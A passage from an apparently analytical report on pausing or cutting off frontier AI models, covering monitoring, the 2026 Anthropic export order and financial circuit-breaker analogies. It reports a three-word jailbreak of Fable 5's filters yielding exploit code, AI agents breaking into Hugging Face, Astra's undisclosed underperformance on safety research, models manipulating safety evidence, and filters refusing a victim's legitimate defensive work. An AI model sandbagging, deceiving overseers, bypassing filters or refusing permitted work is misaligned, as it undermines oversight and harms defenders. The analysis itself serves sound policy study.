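The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects before funding. The new policy excluded surveillance of natural viruses and vaccine development from its definition of the riskiest work, so neither needed an exception any longer. Reviewers did not clear two of the best-known bird flu projects until 2018, so some research remained on hold after the pause ended.

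In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and had one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to drugs. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers study drug-resistant strains to learn why treatments fail. The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one, which left the suspension with no end date.

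The same delay to protective work could matter more in OpenAI's pause than in the two virus pauses, because competing AI companies keep building stronger models while one of them pauses. Viruses don't become more dangerous because a rival laboratory has more money. But the practical difficulty is similar, because a rule defined by what an experiment might produce will often restrict the people trying to defend against it.

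### Does a pause free people and computers for safety?

Supporters of pauses can reply that stopping other work frees staff and computing power for safety work. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment during its pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also putting more computing power into understanding how its models reason and act.

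Anthropic offers a clearer example from before the July incidents. In April 2026 it froze all changes to the environments it used for reinforcement learning for about a month, because its teams were producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. It readmitted those environments only after they were fixed. The freeze was narrow, and Anthropic chose it to do this safety work.

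Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. These moves took precedence over other work, "including research" where necessary. Anthropic doesn't specify which research was affected, so some of it may have been safety research. Better security is also a safeguard, but time spent on it isn't available for alignment research.

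A pause might also help a company keep its safety staff. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several of the company's senior safety staff had already left. His claim is plausible, but nobody can observe how many people would have resigned without the pause.

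The computers and staff freed by a pause can't always move to safety work straight away. Computers that had been training a large model can't run agent experiments until they meet the new security standard, and few engineers are available to upgrade them. Staff from other teams also need time to learn the work.

A rough calculation shows what the reply depends on. Suppose that *N* safety researchers lose a share *q* of their work for *t* weeks, while *M* people from other teams do safety work for *u* weeks, each with a fraction *r* of a regular safety researcher's productivity. The pause adds to safety research overall if

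*r* × *M* × *u* > *q* × *N* × *t*.

In an invented example, 100 safety researchers lose 40% of their work for three weeks during a pause, a total of 120 researcher-weeks. If 60 people join them for six weeks, the newcomers make up the loss as long as they are at least a third as productive as the regular researchers. This calculation treats all safety work as interchangeable. If the lost work included the only experiments that could reveal a serious fault in the new model, extra work elsewhere would not make up for it.

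The effect of a pause also depends on what else stops. If a company delays its safety research and its next model by the same three weeks, its safety researchers have as much working time before that model as before the pause was imposed, but less before the models of any rival that carried on. If safety work restarts first, as OpenAI intended, they may even have more time before their own company's models, though still less before rivals' models.

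OpenAI probably has most of the records needed to test the reply, because it reviewed its workloads one at a time. For each workload, it could publish when the work stopped and restarted, whether its purpose was safety, and whether researchers used another model in the meantime. It would also need to distinguish staff who moved into alignment research from those who moved into security, and to report which planned safety results arrived late. It would be most useful to know whether any of those results arrived after a decision they should have informed, such as restarting the large training run on 28 August or releasing Astra.

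## What happens to monitoring after a shutdown?

Developers monitor their models by recording what the models do and searching the records for signs of danger. There are too many records for people to read them all, so other AI models do much of the searching. A shutdown can weaken monitoring because it may remove a model that searches the records, and because it stops the withdrawn model from producing new records.

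### AI models do much of the monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered internal monitoring system. The first layer consists of activation probes, small detectors that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. They run on every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces. When a probe detects something suspicious, more capable and more expensive systems take over, including a model that reviews the activity and an agent that investigates it, before people respond.

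Anthropic also plans to have AI search its development logs, and it says in its current policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments.

If a company uses its strongest model to monitor all the others and a tripwire forces a pause on that model, an older model has to check the ones still running. The older model might make errors like those GPT-5.6 Sol made when it read transcripts for the outside investigators of the July break-in. A stronger model might have made the same mistakes, but the company can't test this while its strongest model is paused.

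The effect of a pause on monitoring depends partly on how the pause is worded. A ban on all agents that use tools could switch off an investigating agent along with the agents it was checking. A deployment halt does less harm, since the company can still use the model internally. But some access cutoffs also apply inside the company, such as the US export order of June 2026, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

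A weaker monitor is sometimes better. A company that stops a model for behaving deceptively shouldn't trust that model's reports on other models. Anthropic's policy warns that capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Astra's undisclosed underperformance on safety research is a milder example. The company loses a good monitor only if the stopped model was both more capable than its replacement and at least as trustworthy. This loss is inferred from how the companies work and has not so far been documented in the 2026 pauses.

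### A withdrawn model produces no new records

Some failures appear only when large numbers of people use a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find them at OpenAI, using reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of trouble. The method needs both users and a capable model to examine their responses.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Halting deployment stops only the monitoring of customers' use. Pausing all use of the model can stop all three, because tests and audits also need a running model.

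Records of attempted misuse can also show whether the company was right to withdraw the model. While customers are using it, the company can see how often people try to get past the safeguards, how often they succeed and what they want. After a withdrawal it can't, so if the response was a false trip, the company stops receiving much of the evidence that could have revealed the mistake. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June to comply with the export order, it could no longer learn what those customers would have tried to do with them.

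A company can replace some of this evidence. Anthropic already runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and it could give the same people access to a withdrawn model. Their work would show what an attacker could do, but not how many attackers are trying. Some people who wanted to misuse the model will switch to the company's older models, where their attempts still leave records. Others will go to a competitor or run a freely available model on their own computers, and the company will learn nothing about them.

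Old records help for a while if the company keeps them. But a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will have none from before the shutdown by the sixth week, unless someone has ordered staff to preserve them.

### Outside testers can lose access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, gives developers and the public a second opinion on new models. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. In April 2026, it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

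Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials suspected that it was aligning itself with the Trump administration, but had no confirmation at the time. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier, which is evidence against a general ban.

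Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this pressure. A senior US official said that the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, a claim that is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra. Anthropic appeared to have complied by withholding Mythos 5.1, but it declined to comment, so its reason can only be inferred.

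The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. By then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for six weeks. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had also come out on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House request covered them. AISI can still test a released model, but its findings come too late to influence the release.

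The request did not involve a tripwire, and the official said it applied to models because they were new, regardless of their capabilities. But a tripwire that ended all foreign access to models with dangerous hacking skills would also shut out AISI, unless it exempted foreign testers. American testers could do some of AISI's work, but they might not be able to do all of it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its US counterpart. Arranging access can also be slow. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

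### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Monitoring can also trigger a tripwire. This happens on a small scale under OpenAI's rule of August 2026, which requires staff to pause an activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. OpenAI aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If both steps take the full half hour, a dangerous run can continue for an hour after detection.

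"Conclusively" is a demanding standard. Reviewers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Fortune (2026) noted that research by Anthropic and others had found that this text doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. Reviewers therefore can't clear an alert just because the reasoning looks innocent, and also have to check what the model did.

A real danger can be quick to confirm. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began its review within minutes and soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project. The team then stopped all related evaluations. But this was a single alert, and the team running the test was there to deal with it. A company that gets many alerts a day can't count on confirming a danger this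 quickly.

OpenAI's rule initially required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, meaning the computing used to run those models rather than train them. The increase as a share of OpenAI's total computing is smaller, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company did not say how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be about 10% of all its inference computing. A spokesperson said that the 20% figure covered internal research and that customers would not pay for it.

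### How false alarms wear a monitor down

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day, of which two are dangerous. Its monitor detects 90% of dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces 1.8 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about one alert in 57 is real.

The company applies a rule like OpenAI's. If reviewers clear 95% of the 100 daily false alerts in time, they still have to halt five harmless sessions a day. An alert arrives every 14 minutes on average, day and night. If each review took the full half hour, an average of two would be in progress at once, and sometimes several more.

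Halting a large training run can leave thousands of processors idle, which is far more disruptive than halting a short coding task. The managers of that run will soon ask for fewer alarms, and the easiest way to reduce them is to have the monitor report only the most suspicious sessions. Suppose this cuts the false alarm rate to 0.02% but also lowers the detection rate to 60%. The table compares this with changing the speed of review.

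| Arrangement | False alerts a day | Harmless sessions halted a day | Dangerous sessions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor, 95% of false alerts cleared in time | 100 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Looser monitor, 95% cleared in time | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Original monitor, 99% cleared in time | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Original monitor, 80% cleared in time | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

Loosening the monitor and speeding up the review each reduce the number of halted harmless sessions from five to one. But the looser monitor misses about 24 dangerous sessions a month instead of six. Faster review doesn't increase the number of missed dangerous sessions, although the company has to pay for more reviewers or better tools.

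Loosening the monitor may still look like the less harmful option, because a missed dangerous session may never be discovered, while everyone notices a halted training run. The table also doesn't account for reviewers clearing true alerts by mistake. Some probably will after dozens of false alarms in a row, so reducing false alarms can improve safety too, as long as detection doesn't fall as well.

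The last row of the table shows how a pause could make the problem worse. If reviewers depend on a strong model to sort alerts and lose it in a pause, they may clear only 80% of the alerts in time and halt 20 harmless sessions a day instead of five. The pressure to loosen the monitor would then grow at a time when the company is worried enough to have paused its best model.

### When stopping a model helps monitoring

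A stopped model needs no monitoring. In the example, halting all sessions for 30 days would prevent about 60 dangerous ones, including the six that the monitor would have missed. The company would lose the records of the other 54, but preventing a dangerous session is usually better than having a record of it. The halt would also free the reviewers and computing power used for monitoring. But it would stop about three million harmless sessions, and it would prevent fewer than 60 dangerous ones if some of the people behind them switched to another model.

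A company can also use a pause to extend its monitoring, as OpenAI did in August. Before the July break-in, it had mainly monitored internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, leaving some other work with tools unmonitored. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, according to the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI's response to a tripwire also strengthened monitoring directly: after its preliminary finding of 7 August, it added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools.

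Engineers can only partly check their monitors while all models are switched off. OpenAI tests its monitors against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic to see what they are finding. During a complete pause, engineers can still use recorded incidents, but simulated attacks usually need a running model, and there is no current traffic to audit. A pause that allows some closely watched use therefore gives engineers a better chance of finding faults in a new monitor before the company relies on it.

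## Do access cutoffs hurt attackers or defenders more?

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both, and cutting off access to it hurts both. How much each side loses depends on who was using the model and what they can switch to. The clearest case so far is from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks.

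### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started this programme in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, so that defenders could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploited them.

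Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026) explained in *‘Fix this code’* that US export rules count giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, even if that person is in the country. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

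This order was discretionary and not triggered by a threshold set in advance, so it shows what a broad cutoff does to a model's users, but not how a fixed rule performs. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China, but never one covering every foreigner in the world. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

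IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offered a plausible explanation for the order's odd scope, which is that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem quickly and export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If so, foreign defenders lost access because of the law the government used, not because anyone thought they were dangerous.

### Who lost access and who kept it

Glasswing's vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everybody else. Some, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Dragos, whose software protects the control systems of power grids, water systems and pipelines, had joined Glasswing to search its own products for unknown flaws, and it could continue that search with Mythos Preview.

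An order aimed at foreigners also took Mythos 5 away from some analysts at the US National Security Agency, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official, quoted second-hand in the article, said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, lost Mythos too because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Another person familiar with the matter said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions.

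Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models. Any of them who worked on Fable 5's filters could no longer test a repair on the model itself, so the order may have slowed work that could get the order lifted.

The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same article lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access to Mythos. Other accounts suggest that ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes terms that were still under discussion when the order arrived. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews's *The EU got access to Anthropic's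 most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The order lasted less than three weeks, so it can explain only part of that delay.

The government began easing the controls on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that these were roughly 100 or more US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and that the list was not public. For four days, these organisations could use Mythos 5 while Fable 5, which had more filters, remained blocked for everyone. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

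### Was the danger real?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They gave the model code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems, but it refused. When they wrote "fix this code" instead, it produced repairs. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case the model itself produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. An attacker could use the same request to find a program's weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

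Officials had reason to take this seriously. Fable 5 had the hacking skills of Mythos 5 underneath its filters, and Anthropic had released it to hundreds of millions of people. The company itself expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass that would unlock a wide range of those skills. If three ordinary words could get past the filters within days of the launch, officials might well have wondered what a determined attacker could do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive about the three-word bypass and that he had refused to fix it.

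The government may also have worried about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such a group could use the model for attacks or train a copy on its answers. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the export controls. If the group had been using Mythos Preview, the order was a poor remedy, because it left that model available to some organisations.

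Anthropic's main evidence that the order was a mistake comes from testing whether other models could do the same work as Fable 5. It gave them the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable models found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic could not switch off.

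This is good evidence that the bypass, as Amazon had used it, gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, similarly found that the bypass had not unlocked the most worrying ability of the Mythos models, which is to combine several flaws into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the US government's testing body, considered both the old and the new filters extraordinarily strong.

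As a response to the bypass, the order looks like a false trip under the report's definition. The suspicion about China is harder to judge because Albergotti could not establish which group was involved or how it gained access.

### The experts' letter and the missing measurements

On 14 June a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order, which they argued hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). SC Media reported that the letter soon had 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former security chiefs. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models could do the code review that had alarmed the government.

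A weakness of this argument is that if other models are nearly as good, defenders lose as little in a cutoff as attackers do. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other, and added that most defenders had never had access to Mythos because Glasswing was so exclusive. The signatories' case also depends on attackers being able to switch models more easily than defenders, which is plausible. A criminal can try a new model right away, but a bank's security team may need approval before it sends code to a new supplier, and its managers may forbid Chinese models altogether.

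But nobody in this dispute gave figures for the harm to defenders. Neither the letter nor the reports on the cutoff counted the flaws that stayed open or the attacks that succeeded because a defender lacked one of the two models. Defense One wrote only that the change could disrupt some of the NSA's work. The benefit is just as uncertain, since Anthropic knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, and no public evidence identified an attacker the order had stopped.

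The harm to defenders was probably modest. They had used the new models for only three days, so few could have built their work around them, and they could turn to older models during the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Withdrawing a model that security teams had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive. Anthropic could still learn from the June cutoff by comparing Glasswing members that kept Mythos Preview with those that lost all access. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a difference in how many flaws they found or how fast they repaired them would directly measure the harm from the cutoff.

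One drawback of the order remained after it ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Its filters already had a deliberate safety margin: they blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that they would catch nearly all the harmful ones. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had bypassed part of this margin without reaching anything dangerous, and the new filter made the safeguards even stricter.

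When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so users get a worse answer rather than none. Moussouris had predicted that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defence. She seems to have been wrong about the first part, at least for this exact technique, and right about the second. After the models were back, she was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating how serious a bypass is, which might make such a broad response to a minor bypass less likely.

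### When filters blocked the victim of an attack

A month after the order, filters hindered defenders at Hugging Face, though no official had decided that they should. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during the July test that later led OpenAI to pause training.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted to know what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually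 have taken days.

These blocks were small tripwire responses, because the providers had decided in advance which kinds of request were too dangerous and the refusals followed automatically. They were false alarms, since the requests came from the victim. Unlike the June order, this case is evidence of how a fixed rule performs. The rule failed because it relied on the content of a request, and an investigator has to submit much the same content as an attacker. The filters did not stop the actual intruder, because OpenAI's models were running inside the company and not through a customer's account.

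The size of the harm is again unknown, because Hugging Face did not report how much time it lost to the refusals or any damage from them. Its staff saw an advantage in the switch, since the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's own systems. They wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Others drew stronger conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Delangue has an interest in saying so because his business depends on open models, but the point is hard to dispute. Sacks wrote that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Five weeks earlier,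 he had defended the order that led Anthropic to tighten its filters.

Few defenders could have switched as easily. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, and it had the computers and staff to run one at short notice. It was also lucky that GLM 5.2 was available, since the model had come out only in mid-June. A hospital in the same position might have had to read its logs by hand.

### How substitution changes the result

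An invented example shows why the ease of switching matters. Suppose that a model helps defenders find 100 flaws a week and attackers find 20, until a cutoff forces both sides to use other models. If defenders then find 50% as many flaws as before and attackers find 90% as many, defenders find 50 fewer a week and attackers only 2 fewer. If the percentages are swapped, each side finds 10 fewer.

These counts don't settle which result is better, because the flaws do different amounts of harm. Attackers look for flaws in order to use them. A flaw that a defender fails to find does harm only if an attacker finds it later. Call the chance of this *f*, and assume for simplicity that attackers exploit every flaw they find and that each exploited flaw does equal damage. The cutoff then reduces the total harm if

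flaws lost to attackers > *f* × flaws lost to defenders.

| Work that other models restore | Flaws lost to defenders each week | Flaws lost to attackers each week | Cutoff reduces harm if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for defenders, 90% for attackers | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 90% for both | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 90% for defenders, 50% for attackers | 10 | 10 | 100% |

In the last row, the cutoff is almost certain to help, even though attackers and defenders lose the same number of flaws. In the first row, defenders lose 25 times as many flaws as attackers, but the cutoff still helps if attackers find very few of the flaws that defenders miss. If *f* is 2%, the 50 missed flaws lead to one extra attack, while the cutoff prevents two. If *f* is 10%, they lead to five extra attacks, so the cutoff causes more attacks than it prevents.

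Nobody knows the value of *f*, but it should rise as attackers get better tools. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security products, so their warning calls for some caution. If they are right, a flaw that defenders miss is increasingly likely to matter, and a cutoff that might have been worthwhile last year could do net harm now.

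The example also suggests judging the two models in the June order separately. Fable 5 was open to the public, so attackers could use it, but what the Amazon bypass gave them was available elsewhere, so the cutoff took very little from them. Mythos 5 was more dangerous, but only vetted defenders were supposed to have it. Withdrawing it took nothing from attackers unless one of them had broken in, so the case for doing so rests almost entirely on suspicions like the one about China.

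If that suspicion was correct, the cutoff may have been quite valuable. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. An intruder who lost Mythos 5 would have had no equal replacement. Even then, closing the intruder's account would have achieved the same thing with much less harm to everyone else, provided Anthropic could find it quickly.

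### Trusted access as a remedy

Trusted access could ease this trade-off if vetted defenders kept the model during a cutoff. In the first row of the table, suppose vetted organisations find 60 of the defenders' 100 flaws and keep the model. The remaining defenders lose half of their 40, so the defenders' total loss falls from 50 to 20. Attackers still lose 2, so the cutoff reduces harm as long as *f* is below 10%, up from 4%. But if attackers steal one vetted account and use it to recover one of their two lost flaws, the limit falls to 5% and most of the gain is lost.

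Anthropic thus has a reason to keep Glasswing small, but a small programme leaves out defenders who need the model. In April, more than 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA is the main US agency for civilian cyber defence and helps protect banks and power plants. The NSA, which also carries out offensive operations, had the model. CISA's access was still only "imminent" in mid-June, according to Defense One. Anthropic may not have been solely responsible for the delay, since CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce.

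Glasswing had grown to about 200 members by June, still a tiny fraction of the organisations that defend computer systems. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. Some security researchers who do have access said they did not understand what kind of access they had or how far they could test the model. The government's list of 26 June had the same problems, since an organisation that was not on it could not see who was or learn what would have qualified it.

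The June order also exposed a weakness that Anthropic could not fix with more careful vetting. Its partners had passed its checks, but the government restricted access by nationality regardless. Moussouris specifically asked for access to be restored within Glasswing, where the case for trusting the users was strongest. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes does not prepare the United States for an AI-enabled crisis, because it weakens the cooperation needed to handle one. A defender in London or Brussels who plans to rely on an American model now has to allow for suddenly losing access.

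Finally, trusted access is of little use to a defender who applies during an attack. ENISA's talks took months, and Hugging Face needed answers within hours. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model, check it, and set it up on their own computers in advance. This protects them against both a provider's filters and a government's order, if they can afford the hardware. Attackers can download the same models, but they could do that before any cutoff, so a defender who prepares this way mainly catches up with them.

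## How does a known trigger change behaviour before it is reached?

The responses described so far did harm after somebody stopped a model or cut off its users. A trigger that people know about in advance can do harm sooner, because anyone the response would hurt has a reason to avoid it. A developer that runs its own tests can test less often, read the results favourably or rewrite the threshold. Customers and investors usually can't influence the test results, but they can act before the response affects them.

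AI developers publish too little for outsiders to measure well how people react to a known trigger before it is reached. The best measurements come from finance, where regulators have also announced in advance when withdrawals or trading could be halted.

### Money market funds in March 2020

A money market fund lends its investors' cash for short periods and normally lets them withdraw it on any business day. Prime funds lend largely to banks and companies, and these loans are hard to sell in a panic. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required money market funds to keep at least 30% of their assets in "weekly liquid assets", which they can turn into cash within a week.

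A 2014 rule, in force from October 2016, added a trigger. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%, its board could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or block withdrawals for up to ten business days. The response was only partly automatic because the board still had to decide. But funds published their liquid assets every day, so investors could watch the number fall.

Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, of which $35 are liquid, and pays all withdrawals from the liquid part. It reaches the threshold when withdrawals, *x*, satisfy

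(35 − *x*) / (100 − *x*) = 0.30,

which gives *x* ≈ 7.1. Withdrawals of about 7.1% are therefore enough. If investors take out 3% of the remaining assets each day, the fund crosses the line on the third day, while a fund that starts with 45% in liquid assets lasts until the eighth. An investor in the weaker fund who wants to be sure of getting out has two days to do it. Leaving costs little, since government funds offer a similar return, and each investor who leaves brings the threshold closer for the rest.

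When the Covid-19 crisis reached financial markets in March 2020, prime funds for institutions lost about 30% of their assets, or roughly $100 billion, in two weeks. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) examined how each fund's withdrawals related to its liquid assets and concluded that the rule's possible fees and blocks had made the run worse. The run ended after the Federal Reserve lent to banks that bought assets from the funds.

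Investors might have fled the funds with the least cash even without the rule, so a link between low liquidity and withdrawals doesn't by itself show that the rule caused the withdrawals. The behaviour of fund managers is harder to explain without the rule. The SEC later noted that some had sold longer-term assets into a falling market to keep their liquid assets above 30%. Without the threshold, they would have used their liquid assets first, but the rule had made it hard to use this reserve in the emergency it was meant for.

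The harm came from the possibility of a fee or a block on withdrawals. No fund imposed either that month, and only one prime fund is known to have fallen below 30%.

In July 2023 the SEC abolished funds' power to block withdrawals under this rule and ended the link between fees and weekly liquid assets. It also raised the minimum for those assets to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now generally charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a single day. Investors may still fear this trigger, but they can no longer watch a published number approach it over several days.

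### China's circuit breaker

A stock market circuit breaker halts trading after a large price movement to give investors time to think. China's took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds that first day. On 7 January it was down 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and down 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening. MIT Sloan noted that it had tripped on two of its first four days.

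*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of why this might happen. Investors in the model disagree about the future, and the optimists borrow to buy shares. Nobody can sell during a halt, so a borrower may be unable to repay if bad news arrives before trading resumes. Optimists therefore sell as a halt becomes likely, which lowers prices and makes a halt even more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The model also predicts larger price swings and more trading near the threshold, and the paper reports market data that support these predictions.

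In the model, circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off, according to an earlier summary of the work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). They tend to hurt investors who trade to share risks, but they can help by restraining irrational speculation.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts on the two January days failed to calm the market and contributed to its volatility. Two days are a small sample, though, and Chinese shares were falling for other reasons. The same index fell about 6% on 26 January, when the breaker was no longer in force. The American breaker halted trading four times in March 2020 after falls of 7%, but prices never reached the next threshold at 13%. A 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where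 a price limit starts a short auction instead of closing the market.

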